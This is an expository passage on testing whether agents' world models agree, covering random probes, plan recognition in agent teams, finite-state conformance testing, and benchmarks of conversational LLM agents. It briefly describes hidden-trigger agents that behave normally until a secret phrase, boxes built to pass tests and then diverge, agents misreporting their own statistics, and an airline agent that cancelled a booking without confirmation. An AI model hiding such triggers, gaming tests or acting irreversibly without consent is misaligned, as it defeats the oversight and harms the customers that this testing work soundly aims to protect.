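Take a graph with four inputs: "the coast road is open", "the tunnel is open", "a van is free" and "a driver is on shift". Each probe asserts each input with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The rest of the graph has three nodes:

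- "There is a route" is an or-node whose parents are the coast road and the tunnel. A probe fails to reach it only if it asserts neither, so the chance of reaching it is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36.
- "There is a crew" is an and-node whose parents are the van and the driver. The chance of reaching it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.
- "Delivery by noon is possible" is an and-node whose parents are the route and the crew. The chance of reaching it is 0.36 × 0.04 = 0.0144.

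If we replace *d* in the earlier formula for random probes with the chance of reaching a node, we need 11 probes for a 99% chance of reaching the route node at least once, 113 for the crew node and 318 for the delivery node.

Menzies and colleagues use the same two rules. For an and-node, they multiply the parents' chances. For an or-node, they multiply the chances of missing each parent and subtract the result from 1. Their or-node formula has a further factor, which this example leaves out. Multiplying assumes the parents are independent, which is true here because no input leads to the same node by two paths.

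A probe can reach a node without revealing a conflict there. Suppose the routing agent believes that the tunnel is too low for its vans, so that only the coast road gives it a route. The two agents then disagree about the delivery only when a probe asserts the tunnel, the van and the driver but not the coast road. The chance of this is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0064, so the planning agent needs 718 probes for a 99% chance of finding the conflict, rather than 318. If it instead asks whether there is a route, the chance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and 27 probes are enough. Asking about intermediate steps can take far fewer probes than asking about final results, as long as the interface allows such questions.

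### Depth, parents and inputs

The number of probes needed depends heavily on the kind of node. Giving the crew node a third parent raises its count from 113 to 574, because the probe must then assert all three. But adding a parent to the route node lowers its count from 11 to 7, because there is one more way to reach it.

These effects grow with depth. The table gives the number of probes needed for a 99% chance of reaching a node when every node has two parents, no two branches share an input, and each probe still asserts each input with probability 0.2.

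| Layers above the inputs | Only and-nodes | Only or-nodes | Alternating, starting with or-nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 2,876 | 6 | 34 |
| 3 | about 1.8 million | 3 | 17 |

With three layers of and-nodes, the probe has to assert eight particular inputs at once, which happens about 2.6 times in a million. If the layers are or-nodes instead, any one of the eight is enough. So a conflict deep inside a model can be easy to find, unless an agent reaches it only when many conditions hold at once, as with a rule for refrigerated vans crossing a particular pass in snow on a public holiday.

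The tester can compensate by asserting more inputs in each probe. Asserting each input with probability 0.4 instead of 0.2 reduces the number of probes from 1.8 million to 7,025. But each probe is longer and more likely to contain a contradiction.

### When identical models give different answers

Menzies and Cukic show the effect of contradictions with a small made-up theory of an economy in which foreign sales rise and domestic sales fall. The agent can conclude that company profits rise because of foreign sales or that they fall because of domestic sales, but not both. It has to explain three observations: rising investor confidence, falling inflation and growing wage restraint. It can explain all three if it assumes that profits rise, but only falling inflation and growing wage restraint if it assumes that they fall.

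An agent that chooses between the two assumptions at random will explain the rise in investor confidence only some of the time. If both choices are equally likely, two agents with identical theories will give different answers half the time. A tester that treated the first mismatch as a conflict would raise a false alarm.

A tester can avoid most false mismatches by repeating the question and resetting the agent each time. An agent that reaches the conclusion half the time has a 1/128 chance of failing seven times in a row, so seven failures are good evidence that its model does not contain the conclusion. Such a question can take up to seven times as much work. The tester could also ask for every conclusion that is possible under some consistent set of assumptions, which removes the randomness but requires the agent to search through all the sets.

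Menzies and colleagues conclude from their simulations that this kind of indeterminacy is not the main influence on the number of probes. But the simulations measure how hard it is to reach a node, and don't count false alarms between agents with the same model.

### How many probes the simulated graphs needed

Menzies and colleagues calculated the number of probes needed for 100,000 settings of their model, varying features such as the depth of the graph, the proportion of and-nodes and the number of parents. The table shows how many probes it took to have a 99% chance of reaching a node. The last column shows how long those probes would take at five seconds each.

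| Probes needed | Share of settings | Time at 5 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 36% | under 9 minutes |
| 100 to 10,000 | 19% | up to 14 hours |
| 10,000 to a million | 23% | up to 58 days |
| More than a million | 20% | over 58 days |

The shares add up to only 98%. The slides also give a second set, from a decision tree that the researchers built from 1,500 cases. The tree uses a sequence of yes-or-no questions to sort the settings into the same four groups, and its shares are 34%, 23.6%, 29.3% and 13%. Both sets put a little over a third of the settings in the group that needs the fewest probes, and between 55% and 58% below 10,000 probes. They differ more on the group that needs the most probes, which is a fifth of the total in the first set and about an eighth in the second.

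These results support the proposal only in part. An agent that needs fewer than 100 probes can check for conflicts using little bandwidth, but one that needs 10,000 probably can't, since exchanging all 1,000 facts in the example above would use less. The shares also come from the settings the researchers chose to simulate. If agents' actual world models contain more long lists of conditions than the simulated graphs did, a larger share of them will need many probes.

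A tester would like to know in advance which group an agent belongs to. The slides suggest that a system could keep running statistics about its own structure and pass this "testing signature" to anyone who asks. The signature would be short and reveal little about the content of the model. In the researchers' experiments, leaving out the number of inputs and the size of the graph made a decision tree only slightly less accurate. But the tree built from 1,500 cases would put an estimated 37.3% of systems into the wrong group. The tester would also have to trust the agent to report its statistics honestly.

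### Are random probes as good as chosen ones?

The slides use the name "Tim's Law" for the claim that a few random probes often yield as much information as many carefully chosen ones. Some of the evidence comes from a scheduling experiment by Crawford and Baker, which Menzies and Cukic describe. Crawford and Baker ran a thorough search program and a random one on six scheduling problems. The random program repeatedly gave a variable a random value and worked out the simplest consequences until it had a complete schedule, starting again whenever it hit a contradiction. The thorough program succeeded in 70% to 100% of its attempts, depending on the problem, and took 66 to 255 seconds on average. The random one always succeeded, in 10 to 68 seconds.

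Crawford and Baker suggested that a few "control" variables determined most of the others, so that a random program only had to get those few right. Menzies and Cukic report a similar result from running their own programs millions of times on tens of thousands of models. A few random searches explained almost as many of the required outputs as a search through every possible explanation.

A few random questions will reveal that two agents disagree about a control variable, such as whether a tunnel is open, because the disagreement changes many of their answers. Most random questions will miss a disagreement about something that affects nothing else, such as the opening hours of a single depot.

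Finding a schedule is also easier than finding a conflict, because a scheduling problem may have many acceptable solutions, while a pair of agents may have only one conflict. A tester that knows which differences are possible can do far better than chance. In the tail lift example, two chosen questions were enough. The evidence for Tim's Law is strongest when the tester has no such knowledge and working out the best questions would take a lot of work.

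Menzies and colleagues say that their analysis covers only the average case, and only whether a probe reaches a node. They do not recommend it for locating or removing faults in mission-critical systems. The restriction on locating faults matters less for agents that only want to know when to start talking, because they can locate the conflict in the longer exchange that follows. But the restriction to the average case could matter to a vaccine supplier, because the one conflict that would spoil a shipment may be among those that take a million probes to find.

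### Watching what teammates do

An agent can also look for disagreements without sending any messages, by inferring other agents' plans from their actions. This is called plan recognition. Gal Kaminka and Milind Tambe used it to monitor teams in simulated football and helicopter missions in *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2000). The members of such a team are supposed to follow the same plan, so if their actions do not fit any one plan, they must disagree about what they are doing.

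In one of the helicopter missions, a scout and two attackers fly together to a landmark. The scout then flies ahead while the attackers land and wait. One attacker fails to notice the landmark and carries on flying, while the other lands. A simplified version of the mission has three plans:

| Plan | What the scout does | What the attackers do |
|---|---|---|
| Formation: fly to the landmark together | flies | fly |
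| Scouting: the scout goes ahead | flies | land |
| Joining: the attackers follow once the scout has found a position | hovers | fly |

An observer with a list of these plans sees one attacker on the ground and the other in the air. The first must be following the scouting plan, and the second either formation or joining. No plan fits both, so the observer can be sure that the attackers disagree. The scout's behaviour adds no evidence, because the scout flies under both formation and scouting.

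Now suppose both attackers miss the landmark. The scout is following the scouting plan and the attackers are still in formation, but the observer sees three helicopters flying, just as it would if all three were in formation. Any rule the observer uses will therefore give the same verdict in both cases.

One rule is to assume agreement unless it is impossible. The observer lists the plans that fit each agent's actions and raises an alarm only if no plan is on every list. This rule never raises a false alarm, because if all the agents are following one plan, that plan is on every list. However, it misses the disagreement when all three helicopters are flying.

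The opposite rule raises an alarm unless every list contains the same single plan, because only then is disagreement impossible. This rule never misses a disagreement, but it raises a false alarm whenever the whole team is in formation. Kaminka and Tambe found the same trade-off for a single central observer, which also had to watch every member of the team.

Both rules depend on accurate observations and a complete list of plans. If the attackers are returning to base because of a storm and the list has no plan for this, even the first rule can raise a false alarm. The agents also need time to change plans. If one attacker lands ten seconds before the other, an observer that compares them in between will see a disagreement that is about to disappear.

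### Why team members can do better than an outside observer

A team member has one advantage over an outside observer because it knows its own plan. When all three helicopters are flying, the scout knows it is following the scouting plan, under which the attackers should have landed. It sees them flying and detects the disagreement. The attackers notice nothing, because they are following the formation plan, under which the scout should be flying. But the scout's detection is enough if it can then call the others.

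More generally, suppose one agent follows plan P and another follows plan Q, and both watch a teammate whose visible action under P differs from its action under Q. The teammate's action can't fit both plans, so at least one of the two agents will see something it doesn't expect. (If the teammate is one of the two, the other will see the mismatch.) When everyone follows the same plan, everyone sees what that plan prescribes, so there are no false alarms.

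Kaminka and Tambe use the term "key agents" for the teammates that need watching. In their monitoring method, each member watches only the key agents and compares their behaviour with its own plan. This avoids both misses and false alarms, but it requires that for every pair of plans, at least one agent behaves visibly differently under one than under the other. In the helicopter mission, an attacker's behaviour differs between formation and scouting, the scout's differs between formation and joining, and both differ between scouting and joining. Watching the scout and one attacker is therefore enough, even if the team has fifty attackers. If one of the other 49 misses the landmark, it will see the attacker it is watching on the ground, which doesn't fit the formation plan.

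### How many agents each member must watch

In *Towards Robust Teams with Many Agents* (2002), Kaminka and Michael Bowling proved new upper limits on how many agents in a larger team must be watched to guarantee detecting a disagreement. Counting the plans gives a simple limit of this kind.

The procedure starts with all the plans in one group, meaning that nothing observed so far distinguishes them. It chooses an agent that behaves differently under two of the plans and splits the group according to what that agent does. It then repeats this step on any group that still contains more than one plan. Each chosen agent creates at least one new group, and *m* plans can form at most *m* groups, so the procedure ends after at most *m* − 1 agents.

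The limit on how many teammates each agent must watch depends on the number of plans, not the size of the team. In a team of 1,000 agents with ten plans, each agent needs to watch at most nine others. That is at most 9,000 pairs of watcher and watched, compared with 999,000 if everyone watched everyone. The limit can be much higher than necessary. If one agent takes a different action under each of the ten plans, the others need to watch only that agent.

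Watching so few agents makes the team more dependent on them. If smoke hides the one attacker that everyone is watching, nobody can tell formation from scouting. Watching a second attacker would guard against this with little extra work. The method also fails when two plans look the same for every agent, such as flying to a landmark to attack and flying there to evacuate civilians. Watching cannot reveal such a disagreement before the team arrives, so the agents have to ask each other.

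### YOYO and the number of explanations

An observer that considers every possible explanation of a large team's behaviour quickly runs out of time. If each of 50 agents could be following any of three plans, there are 3^50 combinations, or about 700 billion trillion. Kaminka and Bowling's algorithm, YOYO, avoids listing them. It guarantees no false alarms, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

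This is possible because an observer that assumes agreement unless it is impossible needs to consider only the explanations in which everyone agrees. For the 50 agents there are three of these, one for each plan. The observer goes through the agents one by one and crosses out any plan that does not fit what that agent is doing. If no plan is left, the team disagrees. This takes at most 150 comparisons. The agents can have different jobs, because a plan can specify what each of them should be doing.

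The observer loses detail by considering only explanations in which the agents agree. An empty list shows that they disagree, but not which agents are following which plan. An observer outside the team will also still miss any disagreement that looks like agreement. Kaminka and Bowling tested YOYO and their limits on thousands of monitoring problems, and showed that the method can handle teams of up to thousands of agents. How often an observer misses a disagreement in practice will depend on how similar the team's plans look.

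The same approach works when the observer can't see the agents. In *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (2002), Kaminka, David Pynadath and Tambe followed a team of software agents running on computers across the United States by reading the agents' routine messages to each other. Such messages are rare, so the observer has to work out what the agents are doing between messages, partly by predicting which messages a well-coordinated team would send next. Kaminka and colleagues found that their methods could follow the team about as well as human experts.

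### Asking compared with watching

Watching takes little or no bandwidth if the agents can already see each other, and it doesn't disturb the agents being watched, so an observer doesn't need a reset. But it does need sensors and a list of plans, which someone has to write and keep up to date. Asking needs less preparation, but every question uses bandwidth, takes up the other agent's time and reveals something about the agent that asks.

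Watching agents and questioning them also find different conflicts. An observer sees only the situations that arise. If the planning agent and the routing agent disagree about which road to take when the bridge is closed, the vans' movements will not show it while the bridge is open. A hypothetical question can reveal the disagreement months before the bridge closes. Watching is better at finding differences between what an agent says and what it does, such as a routing agent that lists depot 212 as open but never sends a van there. An observer is also harder to deceive, because driving a van to the wrong depot costs more than giving a false answer.

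Plan recognition detects differences in plans, not beliefs. Agents with different beliefs can act alike, as in the tiger problem, and agents with identical beliefs can choose different roads when the roads are equally fast. Kaminka and colleagues avoid the second problem by studying teams whose members are supposed to agree on one plan. The supplier and the haulage firm have no such agreement about roads, so the planning agent should not treat an unexpected turn as proof of a different world model.

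A team can combine the two methods by using observation to decide when to ask. Suppose the planning agent expects a van to go to depot 212 and sees it heading north on a road that leads to both 211 and 212. The observation fits the plan but doesn't confirm it. One question to the routing agent about the van's destination will reveal a mistake before the van reaches the turning, provided that the routing agent answers from the file it uses to plan its routes. The planning agent can ask only about vans whose positions don't already show where they are going.

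## Telling apart two machines that have memory

For most of the probes so far, the answer depends only on the question. An agent with memory can answer the same question differently at different points in an exchange, and two such agents may differ only after a particular series of inputs. To find the difference, the tester has to choose sequences of probes.

Suppose the haulage firm lets customers move a delivery to another time. The planning agent believes the first two changes are free, the third incurs a fee, and the count then starts again. The routing agent follows almost the same rule, but allows only one free change after each fee. The table shows how each agent would answer a series of requests.

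| Request to change the time | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent's rule | free | free | fee | free | free | fee | free |
| Routing agent's rule | free | free | fee | free | fee | free | fee |

The rules agree on the first four requests and differ on the fifth, so a tester that stops after four will conclude they are the same.

### States, inputs and outputs

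Both rules are finite-state machines. Such a machine has a finite number of states, inputs and outputs, and is always in one of its states. Its current state contains everything about the past that can affect later outputs. *Conformance Testing*, by Lee and Yannakakis, uses λ(*s*, *a*) for the output when the machine receives input *a* in state *s*, and δ(*s*, *a*) for the next state.

The planning agent's machine has three states: A1 (no free change used), A2 (one used) and A3 (both used). A change moves it from A1 to A2, from A2 to A3 and from A3 back to A1, and only the change from A3 incurs a fee. The routing agent's machine has states B1, B2 and B3 and works the same way, except that a change from B3 leads back to B2, not B1. Both machines are deterministic. Agents that answer partly at random need statistical tests instead.

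Two states are equivalent if every sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from both. A sequence that produces different outputs is a separating sequence for those states. Equivalence is stricter than grouping beliefs by the choice they lead to at a single step. For example, states A1 and A2 both make the next change free, but their outputs differ on a second change.

Merging all equivalent states gives the smallest machine with the same behaviour. Lee and Yannakakis point out that this machine is unique, apart from the names of its states. Someone who knew an agent's behaviour completely could therefore work out the smallest machine that could produce it, but not how the agent stores its states.

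### When the tester knows both machines

If the haulage firm publishes its rule, the tester can compare the two machines without sending any probes. The tester starts with all six states in one group, then separates them by their responses to one change, to two changes, and so on.

| Changes considered | Groups of states not yet separated |
|---|---|
| 0 | A1 A2 A3 B1 B2 B3 |
| 1 | A1 A2 B1 B2 / A3 B3 |
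| 2 | A1 B1 / A2 B2 / A3 B3 |
| 3 | A1 B1 / A2 B2 / A3 / B3 |
| 4 | A1 B1 / A2 / B2 / A3 / B3 |
| 5 | A1 / B1 / A2 / B2 / A3 / B3 |

After the first round, two states in the same group can separate only if some input leads them to states that the previous round separated. For example, A3 and B3 separate in the third round because a change leads them to A1 and B2, which separated in the second. So if a round separates no states, no later round will separate any.

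Every round before that point adds at least one group, and six states can form at most six groups, so the procedure ends after at most five rounds. In general, if two machines with *n* and *m* states differ at all, some sequence of at most *n* + *m* − 1 inputs shows the difference, and the two rules in the example need all five.

A tester that knows the routing agent follows one of these two rules can therefore find out which with a single series of five requests. For two machines with 1,000 states each, a series of 1,999 inputs is always long enough.

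### When one machine is a black box

The tester usually knows only its own machine and has to find out whether a black box behaves the same way. Software engineers call this conformance testing. Lee and Yannakakis (1996) motivated their survey of the field, *Principles and Methods of Testing Finite-State Machines*, by observing that systems were becoming larger and less reliable.

Edward Moore posed the problem in 1956 and used a machine like a combination lock to show how hard it can be. Suppose one box opens when someone enters the right six digits after a reset, and another looks the same but never opens. The first box needs six states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from zero to five. The second needs only one. A tester that knows the code can tell them apart with six inputs, one fewer than the two boxes' combined number of states.

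A tester that doesn't know the code has a million possibilities to try, and each failed try eliminates only one. If all codes are equally likely, 5,000 distinct tries open the lock with a probability of 5,000/1,000,000, or 0.5%. At five seconds per digit, those tries take almost two days. A 99% chance of success takes 990,000 tries, or nearly a year. Adding a seventh digit adds only one state to the lock but gives the tester ten times as many codes to search. An agent that behaves normally until someone enters a secret phrase presents the tester with the same problem.

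The tester knows that the lock's code has six digits. Without a known upper limit on the number of states in the box, no finite set of tests can prove that the box matches the tester's own machine. Suppose the longest test has 40 inputs. A box could pass every test by counting the inputs since the last reset and giving the expected answers to the first 40, then behave differently after that. The earlier formula for random probes doesn't need such a limit because it gives only a high chance of detecting differences that are common enough in a given mix of questions.

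### The W-method

A tester can prove that the box matches if there is a limit on its number of states and a reliable way to reset it. Lee and Yannakakis credit M. P. Vasilevskii with proving how long the testing has to be, and T. S. Chow with a practical way of constructing the tests. The procedure is now called the W-method, after W, the usual symbol for its set of separating sequences. Each test is a reset followed by a series of probes, and the whole set of tests is called a suite.

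The tester first removes any redundant states from its own machine, then works through four steps:

1. Choose a set W of input sequences such that any two states of the machine respond differently to at least one of them. In the delivery example, a single sequence of two changes is enough. The answers are "free, free" from A1, "free, fee" from A2 and "fee, free" from A3.
2. Find a short route from the starting state to every state. For A1, A2 and A3, these are no changes, one change and two changes.
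3. Check the states. For each state and each sequence in W, reset the box, follow the route to that state and apply the sequence. This gives tests of two, three and four changes.
4. Check the transitions. For each state and each input, reset the box, follow the route, apply the input and then apply each sequence in W. Most of these tests repeat earlier ones, but checking the change from A3 adds a test of five changes.

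The routing agent passes every test except the last. After three changes, the planning agent's machine is back in A1, so it should answer "free, free", but the routing agent answers "free, fee".

A box that passes step 3 has at least three states, each of which responds differently to W. If the tester also knows that the box has no more than three, the tester has found them all and can recognise each one by its response. Passing step 4 then proves that every input gives the right output and leads to the right state, so the machines are equivalent as long as the assumptions hold. One assumption is that the box doesn't change during the experiment, which would be false if the haulage firm updated its agent halfway through.

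Trying every transition once and checking only the outputs is a common shortcut, but it can miss a mistake. Three changes in a row cover every transition in the planning agent's machine, and the routing agent gives the right answer to all three. The mistake in its last transition doesn't show in its answers until two changes later.

### What hidden states add to the price

Suppose the tester's own machine has 10 states and 5 inputs, and W contains three sequences. The machine has 10 × 5 = 50 transitions, each checked with a sequence that ends in that transition. These 50 sequences include the routes to every state except the starting state, whose route is empty. Adding the empty route gives 51 sequences to follow before applying W, so the suite has at most 51 × 3 = 153 tests.

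This suite can miss a difference if the box has extra states. A four-state box could charge for the third change and allow three free changes after every fee. Its first five answers would be "free, free, fee, free, free", as the planning agent expects, so it would pass all the tests in the delivery example. The difference would appear only on the sixth change, which the agent expects to incur a fee but the box allows for free.

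To allow for one extra state, the tester also has to insert each possible input before applying W. To allow for three extra states, the tester has to insert every sequence of up to three inputs. With 5 inputs, there are 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 such sequences, including the empty one, so the maximum rises to 51 × 156 × 3 = 23,868 tests. The table assumes an average of six probes per test at five seconds each.

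| Extra states the box may have | Sequences to insert | Most tests needed | Time at 30 seconds per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 153 | over an hour |
| 1 | 6 | 918 | under 8 hours |
| 2 | 31 | 4,743 | about 40 hours |
| 3 | 156 | 23,868 | over 8 days |
| 6 | 19,531 | about 3 million | nearly 3 years |

The real numbers are somewhat lower for boxes with extra states, because the calculation counts some sequences more than once. But Moore's lock shows that the growth is unavoidable. A tester that expects a box with one state but allows for five more has to try all one million codes, because the box could be a lock with any one of them.

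Without extra states, the test is moderately long. Lee and Yannakakis show that the total number of inputs is at most proportional to *pn*³, where *p* is the number of distinct inputs the machine accepts and *n* is the number of states. Doubling the number of states then makes the test about eight times as long. Some machines need a test of that length, so no method can do much better in every case.

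### Testing without a reset

Every test in the W-method begins with a reset. Without a reset, the tester doesn't know the machine's initial state, and each test has to start from whatever state the previous one left the machine in. Every state must also be reachable from every other, or the tester may get stuck before finishing.

Lee and Yannakakis begin with a homing sequence, which brings the box to a known state if the box is correct. The rest of the test depends on how easily the tester can recognise a state. This is easiest when the machine has a status message, an input that makes it report its current state without leaving it. The tester can then take every transition once and request the status after each one. If the status message may itself be faulty, two consecutive requests in each state are enough to check it. A customer service agent might offer something similar if it can summarise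 what the customer has agreed to so far.

Some machines have a distinguishing sequence, an input sequence that gives a different output from every state. Two changes in a row do this for the planning agent's rule. Other machines have no such sequence, or only an extremely long one, and deciding whether one exists can be computationally intractable. Letting the tester choose each input after seeing the previous output helps. In his lecture slides, Yannakakis treats this as a game in which the tester tries to identify the starting state. The tester can't always win, but when it can, it needs at most on the order of *n*² inputs. If it has to fix all its inputs in advance, the number can grow exponentially.

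For machines without a distinguishing sequence, F. C. Hennie found a method in 1964 that relies on knowing the maximum number of states. Suppose a machine has at most three states and answers 0 to the input *a* three times in a row. Counting its starting state, the machine has passed through a series of four states, so at least one must be a repeat. Because the input was the same each time, the machine must have entered a loop, and its current state is one it has already visited. The tester therefore knows that another *a* would produce 0, and can try *b* instead. This shows how a single state responds to both inputs, without resetting the machine. But the length of the test sequences grows exponentially with the number of separating sequences for each state.

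A randomised method avoids the exponential growth. The tester repeatedly moves to the state it wants to check and applies a separating sequence chosen at random. If there are no more inputs than states, the test's length is proportional to at most *pn*⁴ log *n*, so going without a reset makes the test longer by a factor of about *n* log *n*. The method can fail to produce a complete test, but doubling the length squares the probability of failure, which turns 1% into 0.01%.

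However, Hierons warns in *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing* that resets can make testing more expensive and less effective, and so looks for tests that use as few as possible. One reason they can make testing less effective is that some faults appear only in long sessions. For example, if an agent loses track of a booking after 30 messages, ten-message tests with a reset between them will not reveal the fault.

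Many real systems are too large for any of these methods. A program with variables has a different state for each combination of their values, and Lee and Yannakakis describe hundreds of thousands of states as typical. Testers often just try each transition in the specification at least once, although this can miss mistakes like the routing agent's. Choosing inputs at random is even easier, but the machine may stay in one group of states for a very long time if only a few particular inputs lead out of that group.

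### Learning an opponent's machine

So far the tester has compared the box with a machine of its own. If it has no machine to start from, it can try to learn one from the other agent's behaviour. The best-known method is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It uses two types of question:

- A membership query asks how the machine responds to a particular sequence of inputs. The name comes from machines that accept or reject each sequence, where the question is whether the sequence belongs to the accepted set.
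- An equivalence query presents a complete guess at the machine and asks whether it is right. If it is wrong, the answer includes a counterexample, a sequence on which the guess fails.

Suppose a learner trying to discover the planning agent's rule finds that the first two changes are free. It guesses a one-state machine in which every change is free. The equivalence query returns a counterexample in which the third of three changes incurs a fee. The learner then compares the answers to two changes in a row, finds three different patterns and guesses the correct machine. Each counterexample adds at least one state to the guess, so learning a machine with *n* states takes at most *n* equivalence queries.

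A tester can answer a membership query about a black box by resetting it, sending the inputs and reading the outputs. The box can't be used to answer an equivalence query directly, so the tester has to run a conformance test instead, which takes most of the effort. Suppose the learner has found seven states in a machine with five inputs and distinguishes them with three sequences. Examining the 1 + 7 × 5 = 36 routes takes 36 × 3 = 108 membership queries. If the real machine may have ten states, checking the learner's guess with the W-method takes up to 36 × 156 × 3 = 16,848 tests.

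Angluin suggested random tests for this step instead. By the earlier formula, 459 tests have a 99% chance of exposing a guess that is wrong on one sequence in a hundred. The learner then has a machine that is probably right about most sequences in the chosen mix. But the learner would almost certainly mistake a combination lock for a box that never opens.

David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch adapted L* to opponents in *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (1996). They studied two players who play the same game repeatedly, and assumed that the opponent's strategy is a finite-state machine whose inputs are the learner's moves. The learner can't reset the opponent or ask how it would respond to an arbitrary sequence. Instead, it builds a machine that fits all the moves so far and computes its best strategy against that machine. If the opponent makes a move that the model doesn't predict, the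 learner uses it as a counterexample to revise the model. Further play therefore serves as the equivalence query, but without a counterexample the learner can't tell whether its model is right or the game hasn't yet reached a situation where the model is wrong.

Probing an opponent can also have permanent consequences. Suppose a learner and its opponent each earn 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone earns 5 and the other earns nothing. One possible opponent always cooperates. Another cooperates until the learner defects, then defects for the rest of the game. The learner has to defect to tell them apart, and the opponent's move in the next round will show which one it is.

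With 101 rounds to play, a learner that always defects earns 202 points more than it would by cooperating if its opponent always cooperates. If the opponent retaliates, the learner gains 2 points in the first round and loses 2 in each of the next 100, for a net loss of 198. Defecting to test the opponent is worthwhile only if the learner believes there is at least a 49.5% chance that the opponent always cooperates. Resetting the opponent's memory would remove the risk, but the learner can't do that.

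### Testing conversational agents in 2026

An agent that handles bookings by conversation also has memory, but its inputs and outputs are free text. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agent may raise a card's daily cash limit only once in 24 hours. The agent should refuse a second request made within that time, so a tester can't judge its answer without knowing what happened before.

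Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, point out that a conversational agent doesn't answer the queries that L* relies on. Their testing program, AgentEval, instead holds up to 12 exploratory conversations of at most six turns each, or 16 of up to ten turns for a more complex banking agent. A language model then labels the replies, giving the same label to "What is your reservation code?" and "Please provide the confirmation number". The labels become the nodes of a graph, and the user's actions connect them. One graph, for an airline agent, had 46 nodes and 54 connections.

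AgentEval's tests resemble those of the W-method. Each test resets the agent, follows a known route to a node and then does something unexpected, such as confirming a cancellation before the agent has asked for confirmation. But two conversations can reach the same node with different histories, so a node doesn't capture everything the agent remembers. Lin and colleagues aim for effective testing within a budget rather than a complete model, and passing the tests doesn't prove equivalence.

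AgentEval was tried on four customer service agents, for an airline, a shop, a telecoms company and a bank. Each campaign ran at most 50 tests, either repeating successful conversations or looking for faults at points where the agent should check something. Depending on the agent and the type of test, a campaign averaged about 1,100 to 2,200 calls to language models, 6.5 to 89 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and 36 minutes to two hours. These figures include the exploratory conversations and the calls made by the tested agent.

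Across 40 campaigns, an automated auditor with access to the agents' code reported a fault in 150 test runs, and the researchers confirmed 86 of them by hand. The campaigns took about 675 model calls and half an hour per confirmed run, although several runs may have revealed the same fault. In one case, a customer asked the airline agent to cancel an $8,872 booking and gave a reason. The agent cancelled it without asking for confirmation, so it was too late when the customer withdrew the request in the next message.

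Lin and colleagues developed AdaT² to give the tester more specific targets. A language model extracts rules from the agent's replies, such as "all flights in a reservation must have the same cabin class". AdaT² writes one test for each rule as it stands and others that alter it, such as by leaving out a required detail. It learns from earlier attempts which changes produce usable tests, because every attempt requires a call to a language model, and running and judging the test takes additional resources.

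After 24 exploratory conversations with each of four agents, AdaT² produced between 276 and 300 tests per agent, or 1,176 in all. An expert confirmed a fault in 12 runs, nine of them with the retail agent. The researchers' own version of AgentEval, using the same conversations, produced 350 tests, which revealed faults in six runs. AdaT² found more faults but needed 98 tests for each run with a confirmed fault, compared with 58 for AgentEval. The numbers are too small to show which method finds more faults for a given number of tests, and the expert, one of the researchers, knew which method had produced each test.

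Each test may find few faults because the agents have few. Both teams also planted faults of their own to measure how many the tests miss.

| Tests | Planted faults | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval, four agents | a changed policy rule | 28 of 32 on average |
| AgentEval, four agents | a tool that returns or records wrong data | 17 of 29 on average |
| AdaT², airline agent | a changed policy rule | 8 of 8 |
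| AdaT², retail agent | a changed policy rule | 4 of 8 |
| AgentEval rebuilt for comparison with AdaT², airline agent | a changed policy rule | 5 of 8 |
| AgentEval rebuilt for comparison with AdaT², retail agent | a changed policy rule | 2 of 8 |

The results in the first two rows are not directly comparable with the others. For those two rows, the researchers planted each fault in something that an existing test used, so the results show how well AgentEval recognises a fault once a test reaches it. In the comparison with AdaT², the faults came from a list drawn up before anyone tested the faulty agents, and AgentEval missed three airline faults mainly because few of its tests involved the affected rules.

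Reading the conversation won't reveal some faults, such as a tool silently changing the amount of a refund while the agent reports the correct amount. In the retail tests, the agent often worked out the right value from the context even though its tool had returned a wrong one, so its replies looked normal.

Both programs also take the expected behaviour from the tested agent's earlier replies. If that agent quotes the wrong fee every time, the tests treat the fee as correct. The planning agent can instead compare the replies with its own beliefs about the fees. It could also try both sides of each rule, for example by requesting the last free change and then the first one that costs money. A test on only one side can't show that the tested agent makes the distinction, and AdaT² and AgentEval tested both sides for fewer than a quarter of the rules they covered.

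The reset is harder to get outside a laboratory. Both methods assume that every test starts from the same state, including the same records in the agent's database. Starting a new conversation doesn't reinstate a delivery that the supplier's previous test cancelled, or refund a fee. The haulage firm would have to provide a test agent with its own copy of the bookings, and the supplier would have to trust that the test agent behaves like the one that handles its vaccines.

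## Checking which language model is answering

Suppose the haulage firm promises that its test agent runs on the same language model as the agent that books the vans. The supplier can't inspect the model, and the firm probably can't either, because it rents the model from a provider through an interface. The provider could save money by serving a smaller model, or a quantised version of the right one, which stores each weight (a number the model learned in training) with fewer bits.

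Models also change by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions bugs that made Anthropic's Claude give worse answers in 2025. The bugs went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one version. On three occasions that year, xAI's chatbot Grok ran with an altered system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator puts before every conversation).

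A language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so two identical models can give different answers to the same question. Their answers can differ even when both are set to always choose the most likely token. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, used this setting to send 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of the models. The services' outputs never exactly matched those of the copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software. The tester therefore has to compare distributions of answers.

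### How many answers a comparison needs

The total variation distance *e* is the usual measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each possible answer. If one model answers "yes" 70% of the time to a yes-or-no question about whether a depot is open, and another does so 50% of the time, *e* is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

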